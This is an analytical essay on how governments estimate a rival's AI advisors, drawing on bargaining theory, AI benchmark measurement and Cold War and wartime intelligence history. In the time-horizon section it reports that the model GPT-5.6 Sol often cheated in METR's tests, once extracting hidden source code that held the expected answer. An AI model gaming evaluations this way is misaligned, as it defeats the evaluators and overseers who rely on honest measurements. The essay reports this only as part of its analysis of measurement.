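In her chapter of the collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes mainly from a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields, and she places it 15 to 30 years away, with partial versions sooner. Until then, states cannot count a rival's AI as they count missiles, because progress is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters, and they tend to assume the worst. She cites as a precedent the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other contributed to repeated crises.

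Kreps concludes that fast and reasonably open progress would be safer than slow and secretive progress. She envisions AGI largely as an advisor that would simulate the economic damage from sanctions, the effects of a blockade on domestic politics, or the chance of a conflict spreading through proxies. If rival governments' simulations produced similar results, each could better foresee how the other would interpret a move. Kreps thinks the tendency toward sameness that critics dislike in AI writing and art would be an advantage here. Her argument extends the hopeful objection by adding that A's and B's advisors would come to agree with each other as well as become more accurate.

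The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage takes the opposite view of speed in the same collection. He argues that competition tempts developers to cut corners, and cites the shrinking time for testing. In the past, companies sometimes held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testing typically lasted from a few days to a few weeks. He expected that by the end of 2027 machines would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Cold War stability took years of strategic thinking and talks between the two militaries, and Brundage fears that AI could change the situation within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike, "even with incomplete information." Brundage calls this preemptive war, although fear of a future capability is the motive for a preventive attack.

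Both chapters are arguments rather than studies, and they rest on different assumptions. Kreps assumes that governments will be able to see their rivals' benchmark results, scale of training and computing power. She admits that one state might be open while another is secretive, and that China could see an advantage in secrecy. Brundage also wants more visibility but expects that competitors in a hurry won't provide it unless governments set up standards and checks.

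Powell's condition supports Brundage only on speed, since concessions cannot keep up with a sudden shift in power. Fast progress would shorten the uncertain period but make each year of it more dangerous, and nobody seems to have estimated which effect is larger. If A and B improved at the same rate, their odds against each other would not change, so speed would not add this danger. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, expect the major powers to reach each AI milestone at nearly the same time. That is less reassuring about advisors, since two states can get equally good models in the same month and take very different amounts of time to fit them into staff work.

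The signs of progress that Kreps lists also concern models. A could follow all of B's published scores without learning whether B's ministers read the system's output. Brundage does not discuss how corner-cutting would make matters worse. If B put a system into service after a few days of testing, B itself would not know how good it was, and A could infer even less from B's firmness in a crisis.

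### What a state gains by showing, hiding or exaggerating

B could reduce A's uncertainty by proving that its advisors are superior, but in the two-type example it has little reason to do so. If B has superior advisors and doesn't disclose this, A makes the low offer, and B fights and gets 0.55 on average. If B proves their superiority, A offers 0.55 and B accepts. Disclosure prevents a war but leaves B no better off. A gets the whole benefit of 0.1 because it makes the offer and never has to give B more than the minimum B will accept.

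Suppose instead that they would split the benefit, so that B would get 0.6 and gain 0.05 from disclosure. But A may learn enough from the proof to find a countermeasure. If the countermeasure cuts B's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.55, B's gain disappears, and if it cuts the chance further, B would have done better to keep the secret and fight. A state with superior advisors can therefore have good reason to let its rival underrate them, even though this leads to war.

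Even if B wanted to prove how good its advisors are, doing so would be awkward. B could tell A what A's cabinet decided last week, but A would start looking for the leak. B could publish its successful forecasts, but A would suspect it of leaving out the failures. B could avoid that suspicion by sealing its forecasts in advance and opening them all a year later, but the forecasts would then show A which of its activities B had been watching.

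An ordinary B would like A to think it is superior, since this can raise the offer from 0.35 to 0.55. If A already thinks so, B may only have to stay silent, at least as long as superior states stay silent too. If superior states could prove their superiority easily and safely, and gained from doing so, A would start to treat silence as a sign of weakness.

Boasting about future systems is riskier, because it can give A a reason to attack before B has them. B therefore does best if A thinks highly of B's current advisors and expects them to get no better, but a ministry seeking next year's budget has a reason to promise improvements.

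Karl Mueller's chapter similarly advises a state that leads in AI and has a nervous rival to avoid overselling what AGI could do in war or coercion. But he notes that even the American government has little influence on beliefs about AGI compared with companies and individuals who want to encourage investment. A may therefore hear many exaggerated claims about B's AI that B's government would have preferred to keep quiet.

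Reassuring A is also difficult. Mueller warns that foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and believe actions over words. Openness may calm a rival, but it can also make the rival more capable. A state that hides its AI facilities to protect them reassures its rival less than it would by exposing them.

### Giving the rival a copy

Geist and Lohn describe a much more drastic form of disclosure, which they call radical transparency. A state that uses an AI algorithm to help it decide about escalation would share the algorithm with its adversary. A could then enter an imagined crisis into B's system and see what it recommended. They think sharing a sufficiently robust system widely might ease fears and make miscalculation nearly impossible, although they present this as a highly optimistic possibility.

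They also list the risks of sharing the system. A might discover how far it could go before the system recommended escalation, and then go exactly that far. It might also look for ways to deceive the system. They answer that B should only use a system that would stay secure if an enemy obtained it, because it is dangerous to assume that none will. They take this rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, and argue that a system that met it would be much safer to share. Secrecy offers limited protection anyway, because an adversary can sometimes mislead an AI by manipulating its inputs without having a copy.

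The rule suits ciphers better than advisors. A cipher can be public because its user keeps the key secret. An escalation advisor's thresholds are part of what B wants to hide, and sharing the algorithm would reveal them even if the system were impossible to deceive. In the bargaining examples, if A knew B's minimum, it would offer exactly that. B would avoid a war caused by too low an offer but lose any chance of getting more than its minimum.

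Sharing the algorithm would not settle how good B's advisor is either. A would also need B's data and some assurance that the copy matched what B's staff were using, and that assurance would lapse with the next update. And B's leaders could ignore the advice. If A forgot this, it might treat the algorithm's recommendation as B's decision and become more confident without good reason. Geist and Lohn themselves warn that an aggressor who trusts its ability to predict escalation may take risks that uncertainty would have prevented.

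### The dead zone

States have sometimes dealt with such distrust by letting inspectors in. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this is unlikely to work for AI. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and it is used in so much of the economy and the armed forces. A state can therefore disguise military work as civilian, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference would also see algorithms, training data and patterns of use that could expose military weaknesses and industrial secrets.

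Either feature alone would cause less trouble. Inspectors can usually tell a warship from a merchant ship without seeing much else. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but it is used in few areas, so when the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, visits a power station, it learns little about the host's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for a similar agency to inspect the large models on which other AI systems are built.

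They cover agreements to limit AI, whereas A might only want to know how good B's advisors are, without asking B to give anything up. That is a smaller request politically, but it would be at least as intrusive. The model that drafts assessments of A may also write B's supply orders and translate its trade correspondence, so to judge it as an advisor, inspectors would have to see what intelligence it receives, how its forecasts turn out and how often ministers follow them. B could hardly show them this without revealing what it knows about A and how it makes decisions in a crisis.

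Brundage is more hopeful about verification. He suggests that states could track most of the world's advanced computing power and use special hardware to confirm certain properties of a system without exposing the rest. But he wants to verify that systems meet safety and security standards, and a system that meets them can still give bad advice.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join to gain or keep access to government markets. Such markings would help A tell a weapon's software from a commercial product. A watermark might also show A that an advisory system belonged to B's defence ministry, but A would still not know whether the system's forecasts came true.

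## Measurement: what outsiders can learn about a rival's AI

If B turns inspectors away, A can still study satellite photographs of B's data centres, some of the models that B's companies build and publish, and the contracts that B's ministries announce. From this evidence, A can see the early steps in B's use of AI fairly well, but hardly any of the later ones. A company first trains a model and decides whether to release it. Engineers then build software around it, a ministry connects it to secret data, and staff officers fit it into their routine, after which a minister may or may not read the result.

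### Chips and data centres

Large data centres need power lines and cooling equipment, which are hard to hide from satellites. Counting these centres gives A a rough idea of how big a model B could train and how many copies it could run. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that developers used more than ten billion times as much computing for the largest current models as for the largest of 2010. Models improved steadily as computing grew, so counting chips is a sensible place to start.

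Counting chips is less useful for judging one rival in one year. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that new algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given ability requires, which undermines predictions based on hardware. If A counts B's chips correctly but assumes last year's algorithms, it will underestimate what B can build. A can also overestimate B, since most of the chips it counts may be serving B's shoppers and office workers.

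Since late 2024, developers have also been able to improve a model's performance by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Pruet and colleagues point out that this makes a model's abilities harder to judge, because the model may fail a task at low effort but manage it with more computing. A might test B's model with little computing and find it mediocre, but in a crisis B could devote a whole data centre to a handful of questions.

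### One model, several scores

Published models are the easiest part of B's AI to examine. If the developer has released a model's trained parameters, making it "open-weight", A can run the model on its own machines. If the model is closed, A can try to buy access. But even evaluators who have the developer's help get widely different results for the same model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores well by needing few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results with two harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9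 per cent with a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. With this second harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its finding.

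According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the software its maker built for it. A needs the second kind of measurement but doesn't have the software that B's ministry uses. Testing B's model in a generic harness is therefore likely to make B's advisors look worse than they are.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make AI progress look more sudden than it was. News outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The improvement was large, but the popular comparison overstated it by 37 percentage points. Such a mistake could matter between states, because in Powell's theory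 a sudden shift in power is much more dangerous than a gradual one.

Another common measure is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates it from software tasks that people have also attempted. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It had far better access than a rival state could expect, including to the model's raw reasoning, but it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its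 post.

Even an accurate horizon is easy to misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks taking thirty. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst in A who saw B's horizon grow tenfold would need to know where it started.

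The public record has gaps too. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure a model some time after its release and may skip some models entirely.

### How many months behind?

Comparisons between countries usually measure the gap by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated the gap at about four months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead compared scores directly. In September 2025, it ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model led on almost all of them, with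 the largest leads in software engineering and cyber tasks.

Such estimates depend on the choice of tasks and models, and on when each side publishes. Suppose A's companies hold each finished model back for three months, while B's release theirs at once. If B's published models are four months behind A's, B is actually seven months behind. B's analysts, who can see only what A has published, would underestimate A's lead. If instead B's companies held models back for longer than A's, B would look further behind than it was.

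A national gap in AI capability is also a poor guide to what a particular ministry can use. Any government with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so a state with no leading AI company may still have a strong advisor. A should assume that B could obtain a model at least as good as the best open-weight one, whatever B's own industry has produced. If B does use that model, A has an unusual advantage because it can study the same model.

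### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 many people sharply revised their opinion of Chinese AI within about a week. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed roughly as well as o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI had made generally available. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether good AI still required so many expensive chips.

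R1 did bring new information, because DeepSeek had caught up with a kind of model that OpenAI had first shown only four months earlier, and it published the weights and an account of the training method. But two of the most important clues were older. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November. In December it had released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a technical report that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued soon after R1's release that V3 was the real innovation and should have caught people's attention a month earlier.

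Some people who had underrated DeepSeek in December probably overrated its efficiency in January, because many commentators treated the $5.6 million as the whole cost of the model. DeepSeek had said in its report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside opinion changed within days, even though DeepSeek's abilities had grown over months. A government that revised its view of a rival this abruptly might mistake its own late discovery for a sudden shift in power.

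This case is a limited guide to how states judge a rival's AI. The panic was mainly among investors and commentators, and intelligence agencies may have followed DeepSeek more closely. The world also learned how good R1 was because DeepSeek released it publicly. If a Chinese ministry had kept the model for itself, outsiders might never have corrected their estimates.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

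Between August and October 2026, METR worked with internal data for about eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores included those of several unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026.

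Outsiders had weaker evidence that AI progress was accelerating. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in progress and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that adding the internal models rules this out. Zvi also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the field closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

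Anthropic's official disclosures did not fully correct the impression. METR compared the company's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

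METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it remained unsure. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, and that outside observers and policy makers find it difficult to judge the rate of progress (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Evaluators get such access only at the companies' discretion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so a rival government would have to steal the evidence.

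State A might succeed in spying on the hidden AI models of its rival, B. AI Prospects gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected in American infrastructure for years until 2023. So A may know more about B's hidden models than B thinks, but secrecy within A's government can keep that knowledge from the analysts who write its estimates.

OpenAI has published some internal figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, including figures for an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. But the figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 look much alike on this measure, despite being almost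 three years apart, because nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. A rival that relied on perplexity would have thought that OpenAI had made little progress.

Outsiders usually underrate a rival's AI because unreleased models tend to be better than the ones they can test. A government that knows this can overcorrect. Once it accepts that its rival must have a better unreleased model, it can't learn from published tests how much better that model is, so it may base its estimate more on fear than on evidence.

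### From a good model to good advice

Most tests of AI models don't measure advice to leaders, which is hard to score. A computer can check whether a cyber task ended in a break-in, but historians may dispute for decades whether B should have sent its fleet into the strait.

This difference affects how good the models are, as well as how easy they are to grade. Developers have made models much better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. The method is harder to use when success is hard to define or slow to appear. METR addressed the problem by adding longer and more open-ended tasks in its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable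 Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Both tasks resemble advising a cabinet more than a coding problem does, though neither is the same. A state that judged B's advisors by B's coding scores would therefore probably overrate them. Forecasting is a partial exception, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Pruet and colleagues report that AI has recently predicted world events about as accurately as experts. A could test B's model on such questions, but the forecasts that matter to B in a crisis would draw on secret reports that A cannot supply.

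Results from real work also suggest that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. METR's lowest estimate in June was that Sol could complete half of the test tasks that would take a person 11.3 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes gaps like this as evidence that popular forecasts badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. The two sets of tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and OpenAI's figures are its own estimates. Those figures also vary by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. An advisor might be similarly uneven, excellent at summarising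 intercepts but poor at predicting what a foreign minister will do next, and A would need to know which of these tasks B used it for.

B's secret data may matter more than any of this. A mediocre model with access to the minutes of A's cabinet could give B better advice than a brilliant one with access only to newspapers. A seems likely to underrate B here, because A closes the leaks it finds, so B's remaining sources are mostly ones A doesn't know about.

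### What governments are known to use

Official announcements show that governments want AI advice, but reveal little about whether the advice they get is good. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project to use language models and simulations in military planning, starting with the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. That summer the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work. A foreign analyst could learn from these announcements which companies were involved and the most the Pentagon might pay, but not how often commanders changed a plan because of the software.

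Chinese procurement documents and research papers are no easier to interpret. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their system, built on DeepSeek's models, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would have taken human planners 48 hours. Even if the claim is accurate, it shows only that the system is fast, not that its assessments were sound or that any headquarters has adopted it.

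Leaders occasionally disclose which AI systems they use. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. His spokesman said no sensitive information went into them. Any foreign government could have used the same two products, but it would not have known what he asked or when he followed the answer. Few leaders disclose this much, and one who relied on a secret system would have good reason not to reveal it.

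Pruet and colleagues' interviewees often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. He compared forces that can't absorb it to a guest at a banquet who can't open his mouth. OpenAI sells AI to governments and gains if they adopt it faster, but the interviewees who raised the problem had tried to change large organisations themselves. If they are right, a state that judges B's advisors by B's best companies will tend to overrate those advisors.

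A can partly correct for this by looking at its own experience. If A's defence ministry took two years to connect a model to its classified network, B's may be slow too. But A might assume that an authoritarian rival can order its officers to use the system, when such an order could put the software on every desk without making anyone pay attention to its advice.

### When the errors offset each other

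Secrecy about B's models leads A to underestimate B, and slow adoption by B's government leads A to overestimate it, so the two errors can offset each other and leave A's estimate close to the truth. Suppose B would win a war with probability 0.4 without AI advisors. If B's government made full use of them, B's best published model would add 0.1, and a better model that B keeps secret would add 0.2. A knows only about the published model and assumes full use, so it estimates B's chance at 0.5. That estimate is correct if B's government gets only half the possible benefit from the secret model.

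If B's staff get only a quarter of the possible benefit from the secret model, B's true chance is 0.45, so A overrates B's advisors even though it underrates the model behind them. If they get three quarters, the true chance is 0.55 and A underrates the advisors.

Better intelligence can then make A's estimate worse. Suppose B's staff get a quarter of the benefit, and a spy tells A about the secret model but not how little the staff use it. A raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, and its error grows from 0.05 to 0.15. A now believes that B has become stronger, although B hasn't changed.

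B can also become stronger without giving A anything to measure. If a reorganisation of B's staff raises their use of the system from a quarter of its potential to three quarters, B's chance of winning rises by ten percentage points. In the earlier ten-period example, an expected loss of about seven points was enough to make A attack. B has bought no chips and trained no model, so A might notice the change only if it was watching how B's staff work, such as who attends the morning briefing.

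## History: how states judged rivals' hidden technical and analytic strength

Governments had to guess how good their rivals' codebreaking, planning methods and computers were long before AI advisors existed. For some of these guesses, archives and memoirs now show both what officials believed and what was true. No comparable record exists yet for A and B. The closest precedent for a misjudged AI advisor may be a little-known American scare over Soviet computers.

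### The Soviet cybernetics scare

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed cybernetics in 1948 as a science of control and communication in animals and machines. After Stalin's death, Soviet scientists broadened the term to cover mathematical models and computers in general. Some economists wanted to run the Soviet economy as one feedback system, in which a national network of computer centres would collect data and work out the best plan. In October 1961 the Soviet Academy of Sciences published the book *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, and the Communist Party included cybernetics in its new programme.

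The historian Slava Gerovitch describes the American reaction to Soviet cybernetics in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). The CIA set up a special branch to study the threat. On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led its work on the subject, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy. On 20 October Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". He warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have a radically new production technology that used "self-teaching computers".

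The CIA's evidence came mostly from publications by Soviet cybernetics enthusiasts, which Gerovitch thinks its analysts mistook for government policy. Their reports still became quite specific. In 1964 the analysts suggested that the Soviets had chosen a Moscow site for the centre of an automated economic information system and that architects were drawing up plans for it. Two years later they identified 350 computer centres that might become nodes in the government's "nervous system". Using information up to June 1966, they also described a "programmed evolution" of cybernetics under the Academy's Cybernetics Council, apparently inferring from the council's existence that there was a coordinated programme.

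The institute that was supposed to design the system had no building of its own until the mid-1970s. It received its first computer in 1967, a slow and unreliable machine, and installed it in a local high school. Its first network linked two computers. Lithuania had only nine computers in 1968. Organisations that had a computer refused to share it, and officials who stood to lose power to the planners delayed the reform until it was abandoned. The defence ministry was building its own network but would not let the economists use it, because the ministry already got all the money it asked for. The nationwide network was never built (Gerovitch, 2008).

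Some Americans judged Soviet capabilities correctly at the time. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote on 1 November 1962 that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American corporations were already doing with operations research. He added that the Soviets were collecting a great deal of data, but nobody had worked out how to use it well. Arrow then joined a panel that President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, assembled to study the question. Another participant, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, recalled telling Wiesner that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". Wiesner looked for modern automated factories in the Soviet Union in 1964 and found only one, a champagne bottling plant.

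Arrow and Simon had no better intelligence than the CIA, but they knew how hard it was to turn data into good decisions. Their judgment did not end the alarm about Soviet cybernetics. The panel stopped meeting after Kennedy's assassination, and in February 1964 the CIA sent a secret report on the subject to a hundred people across the government. An air force commander later warned that Moscow might impose a "cybernated" system of command on the world.

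According to Simon, the panel could have won years of funding for American AI research by endorsing the CIA's fears. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded the research generously anyway. Gerovitch suggests that the scare helped bring about ARPA's network, which grew into the internet, by drawing officials' attention to how people and computers interact. But his evidence is mostly the timing, and J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the relevant office, had already published his vision of connected "thinking centers" in 1960. Gerovitch's essay, published in *Baltic Worlds*, was not peer reviewed, although it quotes the officials from papers in the Kennedy Library.

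Schlesinger's memo warned that a rival's ability to plan would soon jump, which is the belief that bargaining theory treats as most dangerous. He wrote it during the most dangerous nuclear crisis of the Cold War, yet Gerovitch reports no sign that anyone took the warning as a reason to fight. Schlesinger wanted an American programme. He expected the jump in eight years, which left time to compete, and he expected it to improve the rival's economic growth rather than its odds of winning a war.

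### Japan's reasoning machines

Twenty years later, Americans were alarmed by an ally's computers. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason with knowledge rather than just calculate. They would store facts and rules as logical statements and follow many chains of inference at once. The planners hoped people would consult these machines in ordinary language, much as they would an expert.

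Edward Feigenbaum, who helped invent expert systems (programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists), was among the most alarmed. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing and gain great economic power from it. They relied on Japan's published plans and its recent success against American makers of cars and memory chips. Experts had thought that success unlikely, so Japan's ambitious plans for computing seemed achievable too.

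Other governments responded quickly. Britain started the Alvey Programme in 1983, with about £350 million over five years from the state and industry. American companies formed a research consortium under Bobby Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing programme partly out of fear of another country's reasoning machines, and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. One of the programme's three showcase projects was a system to help naval commanders manage a battle, which would count as advisory AI.

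Japan's engineers built fast parallel machines for logical inference, but hardly anyone had a use for them. Ordinary processors were improving so quickly that special hardware for reasoning soon lost its advantage, and expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed outside their narrow subjects. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

Secrecy explains little of this error, because Japan announced its goals at an international conference in Tokyo in 1981 and welcomed foreign researchers. Foreign observers misjudged whether the approach would work, and so did the Japanese. Levy would not call this a misperception, because it concerned the future. DARPA may also not have fully believed in the threat. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman show that DARPA's managers had their own reasons for wanting a computing programme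 and found Japan useful in persuading Congress to support it. Officials may therefore express more alarm about a rival's AI in public than they feel in private.

### Enigma

German commanders, by contrast, underestimated British codebreakers. Their armed forces enciphered radio messages with the Enigma machine, which scrambled letters using rotors and plugged cables. The army's version had about 159 million million million possible settings. Polish mathematicians had broken an early version in 1932, and they shared their methods with Britain and France shortly before the war. Staff at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, guessed phrases that a message was likely to contain and used electromechanical machines called bombes to rule out settings inconsistent with those guesses.

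German specialists knew of theoretical attacks on Enigma but thought them far too laborious to be useful in wartime. R. A. Ratcliff argues in *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006) that German organisation made this belief hard to correct. Germany split its cryptologists among rival agencies, and nobody built a central staff on the scale of Bletchley Park or imagined that the enemy had. Investigators looked into suspicious losses several times during the war, and each time they concluded that the cipher was secure and blamed spies, radar or radio direction-finding.

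Britain hid its codebreaking by making its attacks appear to have other explanations. Before attacking a convoy it had found through decrypts, it often sent an aircraft to fly over the ships so that their crews would report being spotted. Only a few commanders received the decrypts, usually under rules that forbade acting on them without a plausible second source, so they had to pass up some targets.

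Britain had the same motive for secrecy as the superior B in the bargaining examples, because Germany could counter its codebreaking. In February 1942, Germany's Atlantic submarines began to use an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park lost nearly all access to their messages until December. If the German navy had known that Britain was reading its messages, it could have made many such changes. Britain kept its success secret until former officers began to publish accounts of it in the 1970s.

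Britain was overconfident about its own secrets as well. The German navy's codebreakers read much of the cipher that the Allies used for Atlantic convoys, and the Allies did not replace it until June 1943. Each navy was reading the other's messages while underrating the other's ability to do the same. The war was already under way, so neither error started it, but both led to the loss of ships and lives.

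The value of good analysis still depended on the forces available and on the commander. In May 1941 decrypted German messages gave the British general on Crete a detailed warning of an airborne attack, but he lost the island anyway. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran and later the official historian of British wartime intelligence, thought such decrypts shortened the war by at least two years. Other historians have doubted his estimate, which depends on a judgement of how the war would have gone without them.

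### Soviet bombers and missiles

The Enigma case includes only a handful of German investigations. American forecasts of Soviet bombers and missiles are numerous enough to tally their errors, because American officials later learned how many weapons there had been. The forecasts show the pattern of one government's errors over time when it had satellites, large budgets and a strong reason to get the answer right. They concern weapons rather than advisors, so they can't show how well states judge a rival's analytic strength.

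US intelligence at first overestimated Soviet strength. In 1955 analysts expected the Soviet Union to have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). They assumed that the Soviets would want a large intercontinental fleet because the Americans did, although the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing. The Soviets never built that fleet. After they launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, American fears shifted to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged those fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

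By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The following month, the Pentagon announced that the United States was well ahead. Several historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for this exposed weakness. If they are right, publicly correcting the earlier overestimate of Soviet strength created its own risk of conflict.

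Even in the missile gap estimates, American analysts overestimated only the Soviet missiles that could reach America. They greatly underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, as *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) points out. By 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out in the total. The analysts had assumed that the Soviets, like the Americans, would give priority to hitting the other superpower.

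Wohlstetter mainly disputed a common belief that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces and then built too much in response. He collected the long-term predictions in the defence secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972 and compared them with what the Soviets had deployed by the date each prediction covered. He left out short-term predictions that mostly concerned launchers already under construction. That left 51 predictions, usually with a low and a high figure.

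| Soviet force | Predictions | Middle of the range too high | High end too high | Average middle estimate as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | |

The low estimate never exceeded the actual number. The shares in the table also make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because much of the predicted force was already deployed or under construction. Wohlstetter therefore compared predicted growth with actual growth. The number of Soviet ICBMs grew about three times as much as the middle estimates predicted, and the number of submarine-launched missiles grew about twice as much. Information improved greatly over the decade, but he found no sign that the forecasters learned from their errors.

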